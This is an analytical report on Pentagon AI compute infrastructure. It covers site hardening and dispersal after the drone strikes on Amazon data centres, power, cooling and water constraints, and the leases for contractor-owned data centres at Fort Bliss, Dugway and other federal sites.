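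When the Pentagon runs a commercial model, the developer normally keeps the original weights on its own network. A foreign spy agency would probably attack whichever copy was easier to steal. Moving the military's copy into a SCIF does not protect the developer's copy, though it does protect the secret data the Pentagon has used for fine-tuning and the questions its officers ask.

### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

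On 1 March 2026, early in the war with Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another exploded near a third in Bahrain, damaging it. These were the first confirmed military attacks on any of the largest cloud companies, according to the Uptime Institute, a data-centre research body quoted by Tom's Hardware. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and cited Amazon's support for the American military.

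The first strike caused sparks and a fire. Firefighters shut off power to the building and its backup generators, according to Cyber Security News. Elsewhere, fire suppression systems caused water damage. Generators and sprinklers protect a data centre well against ordinary accidents, but after an attack the generators may have to stay off and the water can ruin surviving machines.

Amazon divides each of its regions into availability zones. Each zone is one or more data centres with their own power supply, far enough from the next zone that a single accident should not disable both. The strikes put two of the three zones in the Emirates out of service. Zones work well when failures are independent, but an enemy can attack several zones at once. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss in Bahrain* makes the same point.

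404 Media reported that Amazon told customers to restore their systems from remote backups in other regions, ideally in Europe. Most eventually did. But in September Amazon announced that it could not recover data that customers had kept only in one of the Emirati zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in several zones. The company was still replacing equipment and had given no date for restoring service.

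Customers with distant backups recovered because Amazon had working data centres elsewhere. A classified system could not move to an ordinary commercial data centre in Europe, so it could recover this way only if another accredited site had spare GPUs and a current copy of the data.

### A few hardened sites or many dispersed ones

The Emirates responded to the attacks by considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The alternative is to spread GPUs across many ordinary buildings, so that an enemy has to hit more of them.

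Suppose a government can house the same number of GPUs in either two hardened sites or 20 ordinary ones, and an enemy spreads its strikes evenly over the sites. A strike has a 20 per cent chance of disabling a hardened site and an 80 per cent chance of disabling an ordinary one. Every site holds a copy of the same model, and spies have a 1 per cent chance each year of stealing it from any one site. All these probabilities are invented.

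| | Two hardened sites | Twenty ordinary sites |
|---|---|---|
| Average capacity left after 4 strikes | 64% | 84% |
| Average capacity left after 20 strikes | 11% | 20% |
| Chance of at least one theft in a year | 2% | 18% |

In this example, dispersal protects capacity better even though each building is much weaker. But if hardening cut the chance of a successful strike to 5 per cent, the two hardened sites would keep 90 per cent of their capacity after four strikes and 60 per cent after 20. The choice therefore depends on how well hardening works against the weapons an enemy is likely to use, and the Pentagon has not published an estimate of this.

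Dispersal also reduces the need for spare GPUs. If either of two equal sites must be able to take over all the other's work, neither can normally be more than half busy. With 20 equal sites, each can be 95 per cent busy and the remaining 19 can still take over if one fails. On the earlier cost estimates, an hour of useful work would cost nearly twice as much with two sites as with 20, though using the spare hours for less urgent work would narrow the gap.

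The disadvantage of spreading compute across 20 sites is that each site needs its own guards, inspections, spare parts and cleared technicians, and every extra copy of a model is another that could be stolen. Training a large model across that many sites is also difficult.

It seems best for the Pentagon to put its training cluster and most valuable weights in a few hardened sites well inside the United States, and to run less sensitive models at many smaller sites, including those near forces abroad. The hardened sites would be out of reach of most enemy drones, though not of saboteurs. The Pentagon has proposed a similar layout, with a training core and regional centres, but hardening every site to the same standard would waste money where dispersal already gives enough protection.

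### Is a government-owned data centre safer?

Ownership gives the state more control over who can access its machines. The state can choose the site, refuse a supplier remote access, and keep running its GPUs if a company goes bankrupt or withdraws, although vendors retain some influence through their chips and models. There is also good evidence that companies take shortcuts. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. American "digital escorts" supervised them but often lacked the technical skill to judge the engineers' work. Microsoft ended the practice after the report. Those systems held sensitive but unclassified data, so the case does not show that companies run their classified clouds this way.

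Supporters of commercial cloud can reply that the government's own security record is poor. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management discovered that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people, many of them applicants for security clearances. Hemant Baidwan, a former federal security official, told GovCIO Media & Research in 2026 that many agencies still had old systems and incomplete lists of their equipment (*White House Centralizes Cyber Oversight of Nat Sec Systems*). Baidwan now works for Knox, a technology company, but federal auditors have made similar complaints for years.

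The large cloud companies also have more engineers and more places to move work after an attack. The state can give security orders without owning the data centres. According to National Law Review, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 lets the National Security Agency demand immediate changes to any national security system, including one that a contractor runs for an agency, without the contractor's consent.

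Much the same people may work in a data centre whether the government or a company owns it. BAE Systems already maintains the military's research supercomputers, and a government-owned AI data centre would probably rely on contractors too. Neither the breaches nor the accreditation rules support the claim that government ownership is generally safer. Government ownership is most likely to help where the state has to keep a supplier's staff away from the data altogether, and only if the state can find enough cleared engineers of its own to replace them.

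## Electricity, cooling and construction time

If Congress funded AI Arsenal in full, its data centres would need about 600 megawatts of electricity, roughly ten times what a large Army base normally uses. Nvidia could probably deliver the GPUs within months, but getting that much power can take years. Utilities have long queues for new connections, and the makers of transformers and gas turbines have sold their output far in advance. Building on military land makes it faster to find a site, but it does very little to shorten the wait for power.

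### From a budget to megawatts

Dividing a budget by the installed cost per GPU gives the number of GPUs. Multiplying that number by the power each GPU draws, and then by an overhead for cooling and electrical losses, gives the power demand:

megawatts = (budget ÷ installed cost per GPU) × kilowatts per GPU × overhead ÷ 1,000

For example, 100,000 GPUs at 2 kilowatts each draw 200 megawatts. With an overhead of 1.2, the site needs 240.

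The overhead varies a lot. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) quotes a world average of 1.41, with 1.14 for the largest cloud companies and 1.92 for ordinary company data centres. It uses 1.8 for company-run sites in hot climates. At 1.8, the same 100,000 GPUs would need 360 megawatts, and the extra 120 megawatts would not power any computing.

The table applies the formula to AI Arsenal, using the earlier estimates of 1.9 kilowatts and $106,000 per GPU, or about $117,000 per GPU in a SCIF.

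| Assumptions | GPUs | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial buildings, overhead 1.2 | 278,000 | 634 MW |
| SCIF-standard buildings, overhead 1.2 | 253,000 | 577 MW |
| SCIF-standard buildings, overhead 1.41 | 253,000 | 678 MW |
| SCIF-standard buildings, overhead 1.8 | 253,000 | 865 MW |

At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference between an overhead of 1.2 and 1.8 would cost about $250 million a year.

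A large Army base draws perhaps 60 megawatts, depending on its size and climate. All American military bases together use roughly 30 terawatt-hours a year, and AI Arsenal would add about a sixth to that if its GPUs ran at full power. If it were split equally across six sites, each would need just under 100 megawatts, which is more than most bases use for everything else.

The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the Army wants a private developer to build a data centre complex at Fort Bliss, a base in El Paso, that would draw 3 gigawatts by 2029. 李's *以土地换算力* ("Land for computing power") puts the investment at around $2 billion. On Epoch AI's estimate of $14 billion per gigawatt for everything except the computers, $2 billion would pay for about 140 megawatts of server power. That is enough for the first phase, about 100 megawatts of computing that the Army hopes to have by late 2027. The full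 complex would cost about $35 billion, excluding the computers.

### Why power takes longer than chips

Before a utility connects a 240-megawatt customer, its engineers have to simulate what would happen to the rest of the grid if a major line failed while the new load was running. If the existing lines are inadequate, the utility has to build more, which means acquiring land and permits. Connection requests wait in a queue, and when one developer drops out, the engineers may have to redo their studies for the projects behind it.

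Dominion Energy, which supplies the large cluster of data centres in northern Virginia, warned in 2024 that new customers needing more than 100 megawatts could wait up to seven years to connect to the grid. Power plants also have to queue. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical plant completed in 2023 took nearly five years to get from connection request to operation.

A developer who generates power on site can avoid much of this queue but must still wait for equipment. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer, which changes the voltage of the supply, at about 128 weeks. By the end of that year, manufacturers were generally offering buyers of large gas turbines delivery around 2029 or later. Demand from AI companies has grown since then, so these waits have probably not shortened much.

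Giga Energy, a data-centre developer, plans to complete a 60-megawatt site in Hunt County, Texas, in less than eight months, according to *Giga Energy signs USD $1 billion Texas data centre lease* (Bacudo, 2026). That is less than half the time a traditional project takes. AI Arsenal would need about as much power as ten such sites, and it would also have to build SCIFs, which Giga does not.

At the hardware price given earlier and a five-year life, 100,000 GPUs sitting idle without power would lose about $130 million in value every month. The Pentagon should therefore apply for grid connections and order transformers first, and order the GPUs last.

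The government could also put priority ratings on its orders for transformers and turbines, as it could for GPUs. AI Arsenal would need only a few large turbines, so the disruption to other buyers would be modest, but some of them would be utilities trying to keep up with demand from homes and factories. Rated orders would not speed up a grid connection study.

### Power supplies for a military site

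The public grid is usually the simplest source of power where it has spare capacity, but at Fort Bliss it has far too little for the whole data centre. El Paso Electric has about 2.9 gigawatts of generating capacity for its 460,000 customers, whose demand peaked at just over 2.3 gigawatts in the summer of 2023. The utility might be able to supply the data centre's first 100 megawatts, but the full 3 gigawatts would more than double its peak demand. As of April 2026, the Army had not formally requested service, and neither side knew whether the complex would connect to the grid.

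Jeff Waksman, an assistant secretary of the Army, told reporters that combined-cycle gas turbines were the "most likely" source of electricity. A combined-cycle plant burns gas to drive one turbine, then uses the hot exhaust to make steam for a second. It is efficient, but generating 3 gigawatts around the clock this way would still emit roughly 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

The Army's solicitation for Fort Bliss and three other bases called for at least 100 megawatts of "behind-the-meter" generation, power that reaches the data centre without passing through the public grid. Strategic Partnerships, a government contracting consultancy, reports that developers also had to plan for the full supply within five years of signing a lease. That would give Fort Bliss until about 2031, which seems more realistic than the Army's target of 2029, given the wait for turbines.

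Two other projects near El Paso avoid large turbines. El Paso Electric plans to power Meta's data centre partly with a 366-megawatt plant of more than 800 small gas generators. Oracle wants 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it, for a campus across the state line in New Mexico. Both designs still depend on a pipeline. In February 2021 extreme cold cut gas supplies in Texas just as power plants needed them most, and an attack on a pipeline could also cut a base's gas supply.

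Solar power could save a lot of gas during the day at Fort Bliss, but it's unlikely to replace the gas plant. Although El Paso has more than 300 sunny days a year, panels in the south-western desert produce about 28 per cent of their rated output on average, so a 240-megawatt data centre running day and night would need about 860 megawatts of panels. These would cover around 6,000 acres, more than four times the plot set aside at Fort Bliss. The base has over a million acres, so space is not the main obstacle. Running through 15 hours of darkness and weak sun would take 3,600 megawatt-hours of batteries, and the site would still need another source in a cloudy week.

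### The Army's Janus reactors

The Army is also paying companies to develop microreactors, nuclear reactors small enough to build largely in a factory. Its Janus programme will provide up to $2.2 billion between fiscal 2027 and 2031, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches agreement with private industry for nuclear micro-reactors* (2026). In August 2026 it matched five companies with their first bases:

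| Company | Base |
|---|---|
| Antares Nuclear | Fort Bragg, North Carolina |
| BWXT Advanced Technologies | Fort Campbell, Kentucky |
| General Atomics Electromagnetic Systems | Fort Hood, Texas |
| Radiant Industries | Fort Benning, Georgia |
| Westinghouse Government Services | Fort Drum, New York |

The companies will own and operate the reactors, and the Army will pay them only when they meet technical milestones. The Army expects more than 20 reactors, including some at other bases. The first is due to operate by September 2028, the deadline set by a presidential order. The Army has committed to 2028 for only that reactor, although TechRadar's *Fort Bragg and four other bases are getting nuclear power plants* describes all 20 as due by then.

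These reactors are too small to run a large data centre. By TechRadar's figures, each would cost about $110 million and generate more than 100 gigawatt-hours over perhaps ten years, an average of a little over 1 megawatt. Westinghouse has designed its eVinci microreactor for about 5 megawatts, while Radiant's Kaleidos would produce just over 1. Twenty reactors averaging 1.1 megawatts could run about 10,000 GPUs, and twenty 5-megawatt reactors could run about 44,000, but AI Arsenal would have more than 250,000.

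The reactors are also expensive. At $110 million for 100 gigawatt-hours, the government would contribute about $1.10 per kilowatt-hour, 11 times the electricity price assumed earlier, and the companies are also investing their own money. That price might be acceptable for a command post that must keep working without fuel deliveries, but it would be hard to justify for ordinary GPU work. Later reactors may be cheaper. Waksman says the programme will have succeeded only when companies can sell reliable, affordable reactors to civilian buyers too. TechRadar warns that uranium shortages could cause delays.

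### What the July 2025 order shortens

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts or cost at least $500 million. It also covers the power lines, gas turbines and other equipment that serve them. The order tells agencies to look for types of project they can exempt from detailed environmental review, and tells the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its permits. It directs the military to offer suitable land on its bases to developers through competitive leases.

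Federal land also helps because the Army already owns it, so no developer has to buy plots from dozens of sellers, and because local zoning rules generally have less force there.

But the order does not remove environmental review for the projects on bases. An Army spokesperson told Truthout that a detailed review must come before any final lease (*Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers*). The U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* states the same policy. Federal law now normally allows agencies two years for the fullest kind of review, an environmental impact statement. In March 2026, the Army chose the Carlyle Group, an investment firm, to negotiate for the Fort Bliss site. A two-year review starting then would end after the planned opening, so the Army would need a shorter form of review, at least for the first phase, to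 open on time.

The Army Corps of Engineers is negotiating the leases and helping with the environmental review, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). Opponents may well argue that negotiating the leases gives the Corps a reason to finish the review quickly.

A presidential order cannot shorten the longest waits. State regulators approve most new power plants and electricity rates, and state agencies usually issue the air permits. Utilities still have to study new connections, and turbine factories have full order books.

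### Water at Fort Bliss and Dugway

GPUs turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Many data centres remove this heat by evaporating water, which uses less electricity than blowing air over radiators. Syed and colleagues estimate that this takes 1.8 to 3.0 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing.

At that rate, the first 100 megawatts of computing at Fort Bliss would use between 420 and 690 million US gallons a year. For comparison, the US Department of Energy's *Environmental Questionnaire* (2020) records that the base bought 430 million gallons from the city of El Paso to add to the supply from its own 18 wells. The full complex would use at least 10 billion gallons a year, or about 28 million a day, which is roughly the original capacity of the desalination plant that the Army and the city's water utility jointly own.

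The wells at Fort Bliss draw on the Hueco Bolson aquifer, El Paso's main source of water, and the Army's solicitation rates the city's water risk as "extremely high". David Fitzgerald, the Army's deputy undersecretary, has promised the data centre will be "water neutral", meaning it would replace as much water as it uses. The Texas Tribune found no clear plan for doing so. Desalination could supply some of the replacement water, but it takes electricity, and El Paso Water had no details.

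Using less water would be a safer plan than replacing it. In the model by Syed and colleagues, immersing the servers in a cooling liquid cuts water use by 98 per cent. Closed loops with outdoor radiators can also save nearly all the water, and they are practical even in a desert because the newest GPUs can be cooled with fairly warm liquid. However, the fans use more electricity, particularly on hot afternoons, when demand for air conditioning in El Paso is also high. If this dry cooling raised the overhead from 1.2 to 1.3, the 100,000-GPU site would need another 20 megawatts.

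The gas plant may need water too. Combined-cycle plants with evaporative cooling typically use about 200 gallons per megawatt-hour, or about 5 billion gallons a year at 3 gigawatts. A promise about water use should cover the power plant as well as the data centre.

The data-centre company CyrusOne hopes to open a site in 2029 at Dugway Proving Ground, a remote Army test range in Utah. The Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians, a tribe with 134 enrolled members, opposes it. In KSL's *Goshute Indian tribe voices opposition to U.S. Army data center proposal*, tribal leaders said the site would draw 500 megawatts and discharge up to 250,000 gallons of salty wastewater a day. They fear the site will deplete or contaminate the groundwater, their only source of water.

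Those figures probably don't describe a site with full evaporative cooling, which would evaporate nearly 5 million gallons a day and usually discharge about a million. CyrusOne may be planning a system that uses less water, but the Army had not described the technology, and even 250,000 gallons a day could do damage in a dry valley. The Army promises in its fact sheet to "minimize strain on public utilities", but this does not address a tribe's concern about its groundwater.

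### Bills, objections and replies

When a utility builds a line or a power plant, it normally recovers the cost from its customers over several decades. This becomes a problem if a data centre closes early or never grows to the promised size. Suppose El Paso Electric spends $500 million on equipment for one data centre and spreads the cost evenly over 40 years. If the data centre leaves after ten years, $375 million of the cost is still unrecovered, or about $815 for each of the utility's other customers.

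Regulators can prevent this by making data centres pay for the capacity they reserve, even if they don't use it. Since 2025, new data centres served by AEP Ohio have had to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they sign up for. This requirement lasts up to 12 years. The US House of Representatives has nearly unanimously passed a Ratepayer Protection Act aimed at data-centre energy costs, according to ExecutiveGov.

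Army officials said that the Fort Bliss project would not affect residents' water or electricity bills. People in El Paso have reason to be sceptical. Inside Climate News' *Meta Wants Data Center in Sunny El Paso* reported that the local utility had said existing infrastructure could support Meta's data centre, then applied to build a 366-megawatt gas plant. Campaigners worry that the plant will raise rates and worsen air pollution.

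*Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom* (In These Times) quotes Ralph Carrasco, who lives near the Fort Bliss site, as saying that the Army had put a burden on civilians "without any real benefit" to them. Such opposition is common. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) cites an August survey in which about three in five American adults opposed new data centres in their area. In the midterm elections, voters in ten states passed 46 of 47 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to In These Times.

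Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen told Truthout that most bases share a grid with their neighbours and would need to draw more power from it. Slocum also worried that the government could protect almost any fossil-fuel plant by calling it necessary to supply a base. The Army replied that it had chosen proposals designed not to burden communities or utilities. Carlyle did not respond to Truthout or the Texas Tribune.

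On-site generation answers part of Slocum's concern, because a data centre that never connects to the grid requires no grid upgrades, but neighbours would still breathe the exhaust. If the developer later asked the electric utility for a backup connection, the utility would have to hold capacity ready for it, and regulators would have to decide who pays. El Paso has some bargaining power because the city owns the utility that would provide backup water to the base. The city has also published a *Draft Data Center Policy Framework*, with tentative policies on the effects of large data centres on energy, water and air.

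### Who loses power first

A data centre needs a power plant's full output all the time. If a military base relies on the same plant in an emergency and the plant has no spare capacity, either the base or the data centre has to go without power when the grid fails.

The Army uses its leases to secure backup power for bases. In June 2026 it invited companies to build commercial power plants at seven bases in Maryland, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania. The companies could normally sell the electricity to other customers. If the grid failed for more than four hours, the plant would have to supply the base on its own and keep essential operations running for at least 14 days, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience* (2026). The base would still need its own generators or batteries for the first four hours.

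In November the Army offered land at nine more bases, with proposals due by 18 January 2027. It will consider a power plant with or without a data centre, but will reject a data centre alone, as Cook reported. These developers must also keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails (Udinmwen, 2026, *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*).

Suppose a 240-megawatt plant normally sends all its power to a data centre but has to supply a military base that needs 60 megawatts during an outage. The data centre would lose a quarter of its power. This would be inconvenient but manageable, since operators can pause training runs and resume them from a saved copy, and may be able to send users' requests to another site. The developer could also install an extra 60-megawatt generator, which would serve as a spare during maintenance.

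The Air Force gives its bases weaker protection. If a developer builds a dedicated power source, the base has the right of first refusal on its electricity during a grid outage, but must negotiate the purchase separately. A base commander would be wise to agree the price before an emergency.

Many bases decide in advance which of their buildings to power in an outage. At Anniston Army Depot in Alabama, a planned local grid will automatically disconnect from the utility and prioritize critical loads for at least 14 days, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Energy Resilience and Conservation Investment Program*. Prioritizing is harder where most buildings are critical, as at Fort Bliss, where the U.S. Department of Energy counted 102 critical buildings out of just over 140.

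Military GPUs make it harder to decide what to disconnect when power is short, because a data centre that runs battle management is a critical load. A sensible contract would cut off commercial GPUs first and ordinary base buildings next, and keep hospitals, command posts and urgent military computing running to the end. A purely military data centre has no commercial load to cut, so it would need backup power for its full load. Running 240 megawatts on diesel for 14 days would take about 5.6 million gallons of fuel, or around 50 tanker lorries a day.

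Civilian rules may also require a data centre to disconnect during a shortage. A 2025 Texas law lets the state's main grid operator order new users of 75 megawatts or more to cut their demand in an emergency. That law would presumably cover a data centre connected to the grid at Fort Hood. El Paso is on a separate western grid, so Fort Bliss would need its own agreement with El Paso Electric about whose power is cut first.

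## Contractor-owned data centres on public land

A government that lacks the money to build data centres can still offer a company land, electricity or a promise to buy computing. The company pays for and owns the buildings and chips. Because AI Arsenal is unfunded, the armed forces may get new data centres on their bases sooner this way. But the terms made public so far give the military much firmer rights over the land than over the GPUs.

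The two most advanced projects are at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The Army chose a developer for each in March 2026, but by early December it did not appear to have announced a signed lease for either.

### How an enhanced use lease works

Both projects rely on an enhanced use lease, a long lease of underused military land to a private developer in return for rent or services. Section 2667 of Title 10 of the US Code authorises these leases. Under the January 2024 text on FindLaw, a military department may lease out land that it has no current use for but does not want to give up permanently.

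Leases are normally limited to five years, but the secretary of the service can approve a longer one by finding that it would promote national defence or the public interest. The tenant must pay at least the market rent, in cash or in kind. Payment in kind can mean repairing the base, putting up new buildings for it, supplying its electricity, or providing other services related to activities on the leased land. Computing seems to fit the last category.

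Congress has more control over rent paid in cash than over rent paid in kind. The military deposits the cash rent it receives in a special Treasury account and can spend it only as Congress appropriates, with at least half reserved for the base that earned it. Rent in kind goes straight to the military. If a tenant constructs a new building as rent, the military is also exempt from its usual duties to report property deals to Congress and get construction projects authorised. A developer could therefore build the Army a secure data hall without the project appearing in a construction budget.

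Jason Walter, an economist at the University of Tulsa, says in DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations* that local governments may collect less tax from a site on federal land while having to provide more infrastructure for it. He thinks payment in kind could make this worse.

A lease cannot commit the Pentagon to payments of more than $500,000 a year, which would rent 11 GPUs year-round at the reserved price of $5.02 an hour. To get more, the Army has to accept computing as rent for the land or buy it under a separate contract. Doran, Morton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* that such a contract would come under federal purchasing rules, which have their own requirements for security, audits and incident reporting.

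### Expiry, default and revocation

The terms for Fort Bliss and Dugway come from the U.S. Army's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), a solicitation that also covered Fort Hood and Fort Bragg. The lease would run for 50 years and could be renewed. The developer would own and operate the data centre, then dismantle it and restore the land before the lease expired.

On those terms, the Army would end up with empty land. The Texas Tribune reported in April that it was still unclear whether the Army or Carlyle, the investment firm chosen for Fort Bliss, would ultimately own the buildings. Army ownership would be a change from the solicitation, but perhaps not a very valuable one. If GPUs last five years and buildings 15, as assumed earlier, a 50-year lease would span the lives of ten successive sets of GPUs and three successive buildings.

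EEI's *Land Lease* (2011), a draft federal lease on the website of the American electric companies' trade association, requires the tenant to reimburse the government for restoring the land after the lease expires or ends early. A bankrupt tenant might be unable to pay, so the Army would be safer with a bond or deposit from the start.

If the developer defaults, its lenders usually want the right to take over the lease and bring in a new operator, which would help keep the data centre running. The Army should insist on approving any replacement, since it would share a base with that company for decades.

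The military can revoke a lease at any time, unless the secretary waives that right. Revocation would be a powerful threat in a crisis, but few banks would lend billions of dollars to a developer whose landlord could evict it without cause. To get anything built, the Army will probably have to waive or limit the right. Even if it kept the right, revoking the lease would not give the Army ownership of the GPUs in the building.

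The Army has made mistakes with these leases before. In 2011 GAO reviewed the military services' 17 enhanced use leases, nine of them closely, and found that one Army lease broke the law that authorised it. GAO later reported that by April 2012 the Army had checked all its leases and concluded that several needed amending.

### Fort Bliss and Dugway

Carlyle would lease about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss. CyrusOne, a data-centre company owned by funds of the investment firms KKR and BlackRock, would lease about 1,201 acres at Dugway. The companies would pay all the costs, from construction to dismantling, according to the U.S. Army.

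Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers* puts the planned size at 2.5 to 3 gigawatts for Fort Bliss and 1 gigawatt for Dugway. The Dugway figure is twice the one tribal leaders gave. The article cites a Financial Times estimate of $2 billion for each project. Bloomberg Law's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) says only that the companies would invest "billions of dollars" in each.

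An investment of $2 billion would not cover the GPUs. The first 100 megawatts at Fort Bliss can run about 53,000 GPUs at 1.9 kilowatts each. At the earlier price of $79,000 per GPU, the hardware would cost around $4.2 billion. The developers probably expect their customers to bring their own chips, as CyrusOne's customers usually do. In that case, the Army would own the land, Carlyle would own the building, and one or more technology companies would own the GPUs.

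Bisnow reports that the Army will be entitled to a percentage of each site's capacity, but gives no number. The Texas Tribune reports that Carlyle would use most of the capacity at Fort Bliss for its own business, and the military would have a more secure portion. In the data-centre industry, "capacity" often means floor space and electrical power, so the Army's share may not include GPUs. Five per cent of the first 100 megawatts, for example, would be room for about 2,600 GPUs, and the Army might have to spend another $208 million to fill it.

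The Army has competing aims. In its solicitation, it said its objective was to maximise its financial return from the land, and it required the projects to be viable without any commitment from the Army. Two months later, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll called the data centres "a critical resource". A developer can't hold a GPU for the Army while renting it to a paying customer, so the Army would have to accept less cash to get more computing.

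In March the Army said the deals were "not yet final", and in April it still had no definitive agreement with Carlyle. Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, wrote to Army Secretary Driscoll that the Army expected to sign a term sheet, begin the environmental review almost immediately and finish it by the end of the year (Escobar, 2026, *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center*).

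It is safer to treat both projects as under negotiation until the Army announces otherwise. On 7 December In These Times described the Fort Bliss land as already leased to Carlyle, but that wording may be imprecise. An Army spokesperson told Truthout that a detailed environmental review must come before any final lease, and in May that review had not begun.

Cook reported that the leases the Army offered at nine bases in November would last only 25 years, with a possible extension. Fort Hood and Fort Bragg, which are among the nine, were also in the January solicitation, but DefenseScoop's *Army picks companies to build commercial data centers at Fort Bliss* reported selections only for the other two bases in that solicitation.

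Halving the lease from 50 years to 25 should add only modestly to a developer's yearly costs. At 8 per cent interest, the yearly payment on a building is about 15 per cent higher over 25 years than over 50. The Army could then renegotiate its share of the computing 25 years sooner.

### How much computing the rent could buy

The law requires at least the market rent for the land, so the land's value limits how much computing the Army can expect as rent. Some accounts of these deals suggest instead that the land is free. 李, summarising the Financial Times, writes that developers do not have to pay for it and that the military receives computing in return.

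The value of the Fort Bliss land is not public. The table uses an assumed yearly rent of 6 per cent of the land's value and shows how many GPUs that rent would pay for at the reserved price of $5.02 an hour.

| Value per acre | Yearly rent for 1,384 acres | GPUs the rent would cover | Share of the first 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $4.2 million | 94 | 0.2% |
| $250,000 | $20.8 million | 472 | 0.9% |
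| $1 million | $83.0 million | 1,888 | 3.6% |

Desert land next to El Paso is probably worth far less than land in northern Virginia, where developers have paid more than $1 million an acre for data-centre sites close to fibre-optic lines and other data centres. Compute is expensive mainly because of the chips, so even a large plot is worth only as much as a small number of GPUs.

The Army could get more from the same rent by asking for a data hall and supplying its own GPUs. A commercial building and its electrical equipment cost about $1.8 million a year per megawatt, including interest, based on Epoch AI's figures. The lowest rent in the table would pay for about 2.3 megawatts, enough for 1,200 GPUs. The Army would have to spend another $95 million on the GPUs, plus electricity, and the same rent would pay for space for fewer GPUs if the hall were built to SCIF standards. But the Army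 would own the GPUs and would not have to share them with Carlyle's customers.

### The Air Force leases

The Air Force says more explicitly that its data centres are commercial. In October 2025 it offered land at five bases: Arnold in Tennessee, Edwards in California, McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey, Davis-Monthan in Arizona and Robins in Georgia. It later added three bases in Alaska. 李 reports that most of the projects added after Fort Bliss and Dugway were still at the bidding or evaluation stage, with no contracts.

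In its published answers, the U.S. Air Force says private companies will own and operate the data centres and use them mainly for commercial work. The Air Force is "neither requiring nor guaranteeing" any use of its own. Any part of the Air Force that wanted computing from one of the centres would have to negotiate a separate agreement. In return for the land, the Air Force would get rent and the first chance to buy electricity during a grid outage.

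This is a property deal more than a way to get compute, and keeping the two separate has some merit. The Air Force can collect rent, then buy its computing from whichever company offers the best terms, at a price it can compare with the market. A package that combines land, electricity and a share of GPU hours is much harder to value.

The Air Force also hopes to move each base's fence so that construction workers and operators can reach the data centre without passing through base security. This would be cheaper and quicker for the developer, but the site would lose the layers of protection that make military land attractive for secret work. Escobar has a similar worry about Fort Bliss, where the proposed site is next to the base's outer fence and close to homes. In May the Army had not completed its assessments of how to protect the site from attack. Army representatives said that building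 deeper inside the base could interfere with training and testing. Escobar doubted that a base larger than Rhode Island had no suitable site.

### Argonne, Amazon, Ohio and SpaceX

Doran and colleagues report that the Department of Energy has also issued solicitations to private developers for data centres at Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina and a former uranium plant in Paducah, Kentucky.

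The department plans to host Solstice, a shared computer with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, on public land at Argonne National Laboratory. Private companies would provide most of the money, and the government would contribute the site and a group of scientific users. Scientists would care most about how the partners divide the computing time. If private investors pay for most of the machine, they will presumably expect either a large share of that time or payment for what the scientists use.

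Amazon and Nvidia plan to equip "AI factories" for federal agencies with 100,000 GPUs. With Amazon's existing AI Factories product, the customer provides the building and power, and Amazon installs and runs the equipment. If the federal sites work the same way, an agency could keep control of the building without buying any GPUs. It would still depend on Amazon's staff to operate the GPUs, and it would need a contract that stopped Amazon from removing or switching off the equipment in a dispute.

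In Ohio, OpenAI sought to lease a data-centre campus on federally owned land. Smith reported in July 2026 that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for the lease. The guarantee would let the landlord collect from Nvidia if OpenAI stopped paying, which would make it easier to borrow money for construction. But a fall in OpenAI's demand for computing could then hurt Nvidia, its chip supplier, as well as the landlord. The government would own the land under one of the largest private AI sites in the country, but that alone would not give it any right to use the GPUs.

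SpaceX has reportedly held talks with the Pentagon about providing computing. A company with its own data centres does not need public land, so the government's main contribution would be a promise of steady demand, which can be expensive. If the Pentagon reserved 10,000 GPUs for five years at $5.02 an hour each, it would owe about $2.2 billion. If it needed only half of them after the second year, it would waste about $660 million. The government can normally cancel its contracts early, but a supplier that expects this will ask for a cancellation fee or a higher price.

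| Arrangement | Land | Building and power | Chips | Operator | Priority in a crisis | Who loses first if demand falls | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Bliss and Dugway | Army | Developer | Probably the developer's customers | Developer | Army share of capacity, terms not published | Developer and its lenders | Developers selected, leases under negotiation |
| Air Force bases | Air Force | Private company | Private company or its customers | Private company | Base can buy power first, no guaranteed compute | Private company and its lenders | Land offered |
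| Solstice at Argonne | Department of Energy | Unclear | Unclear, with largely private financing | Unclear | Unclear | Mainly private investors | Partnership agreed in October 2025 |
| Federal AI factories | Amazon or the agency | Amazon or the agency | Probably Amazon | Amazon | Depends on the contract | Amazon, unless agencies guarantee payment | Planned |
| Ohio campus | Federal government | Private company | OpenAI or its financiers | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI, its landlord and any guarantor | Lease reported as under discussion |
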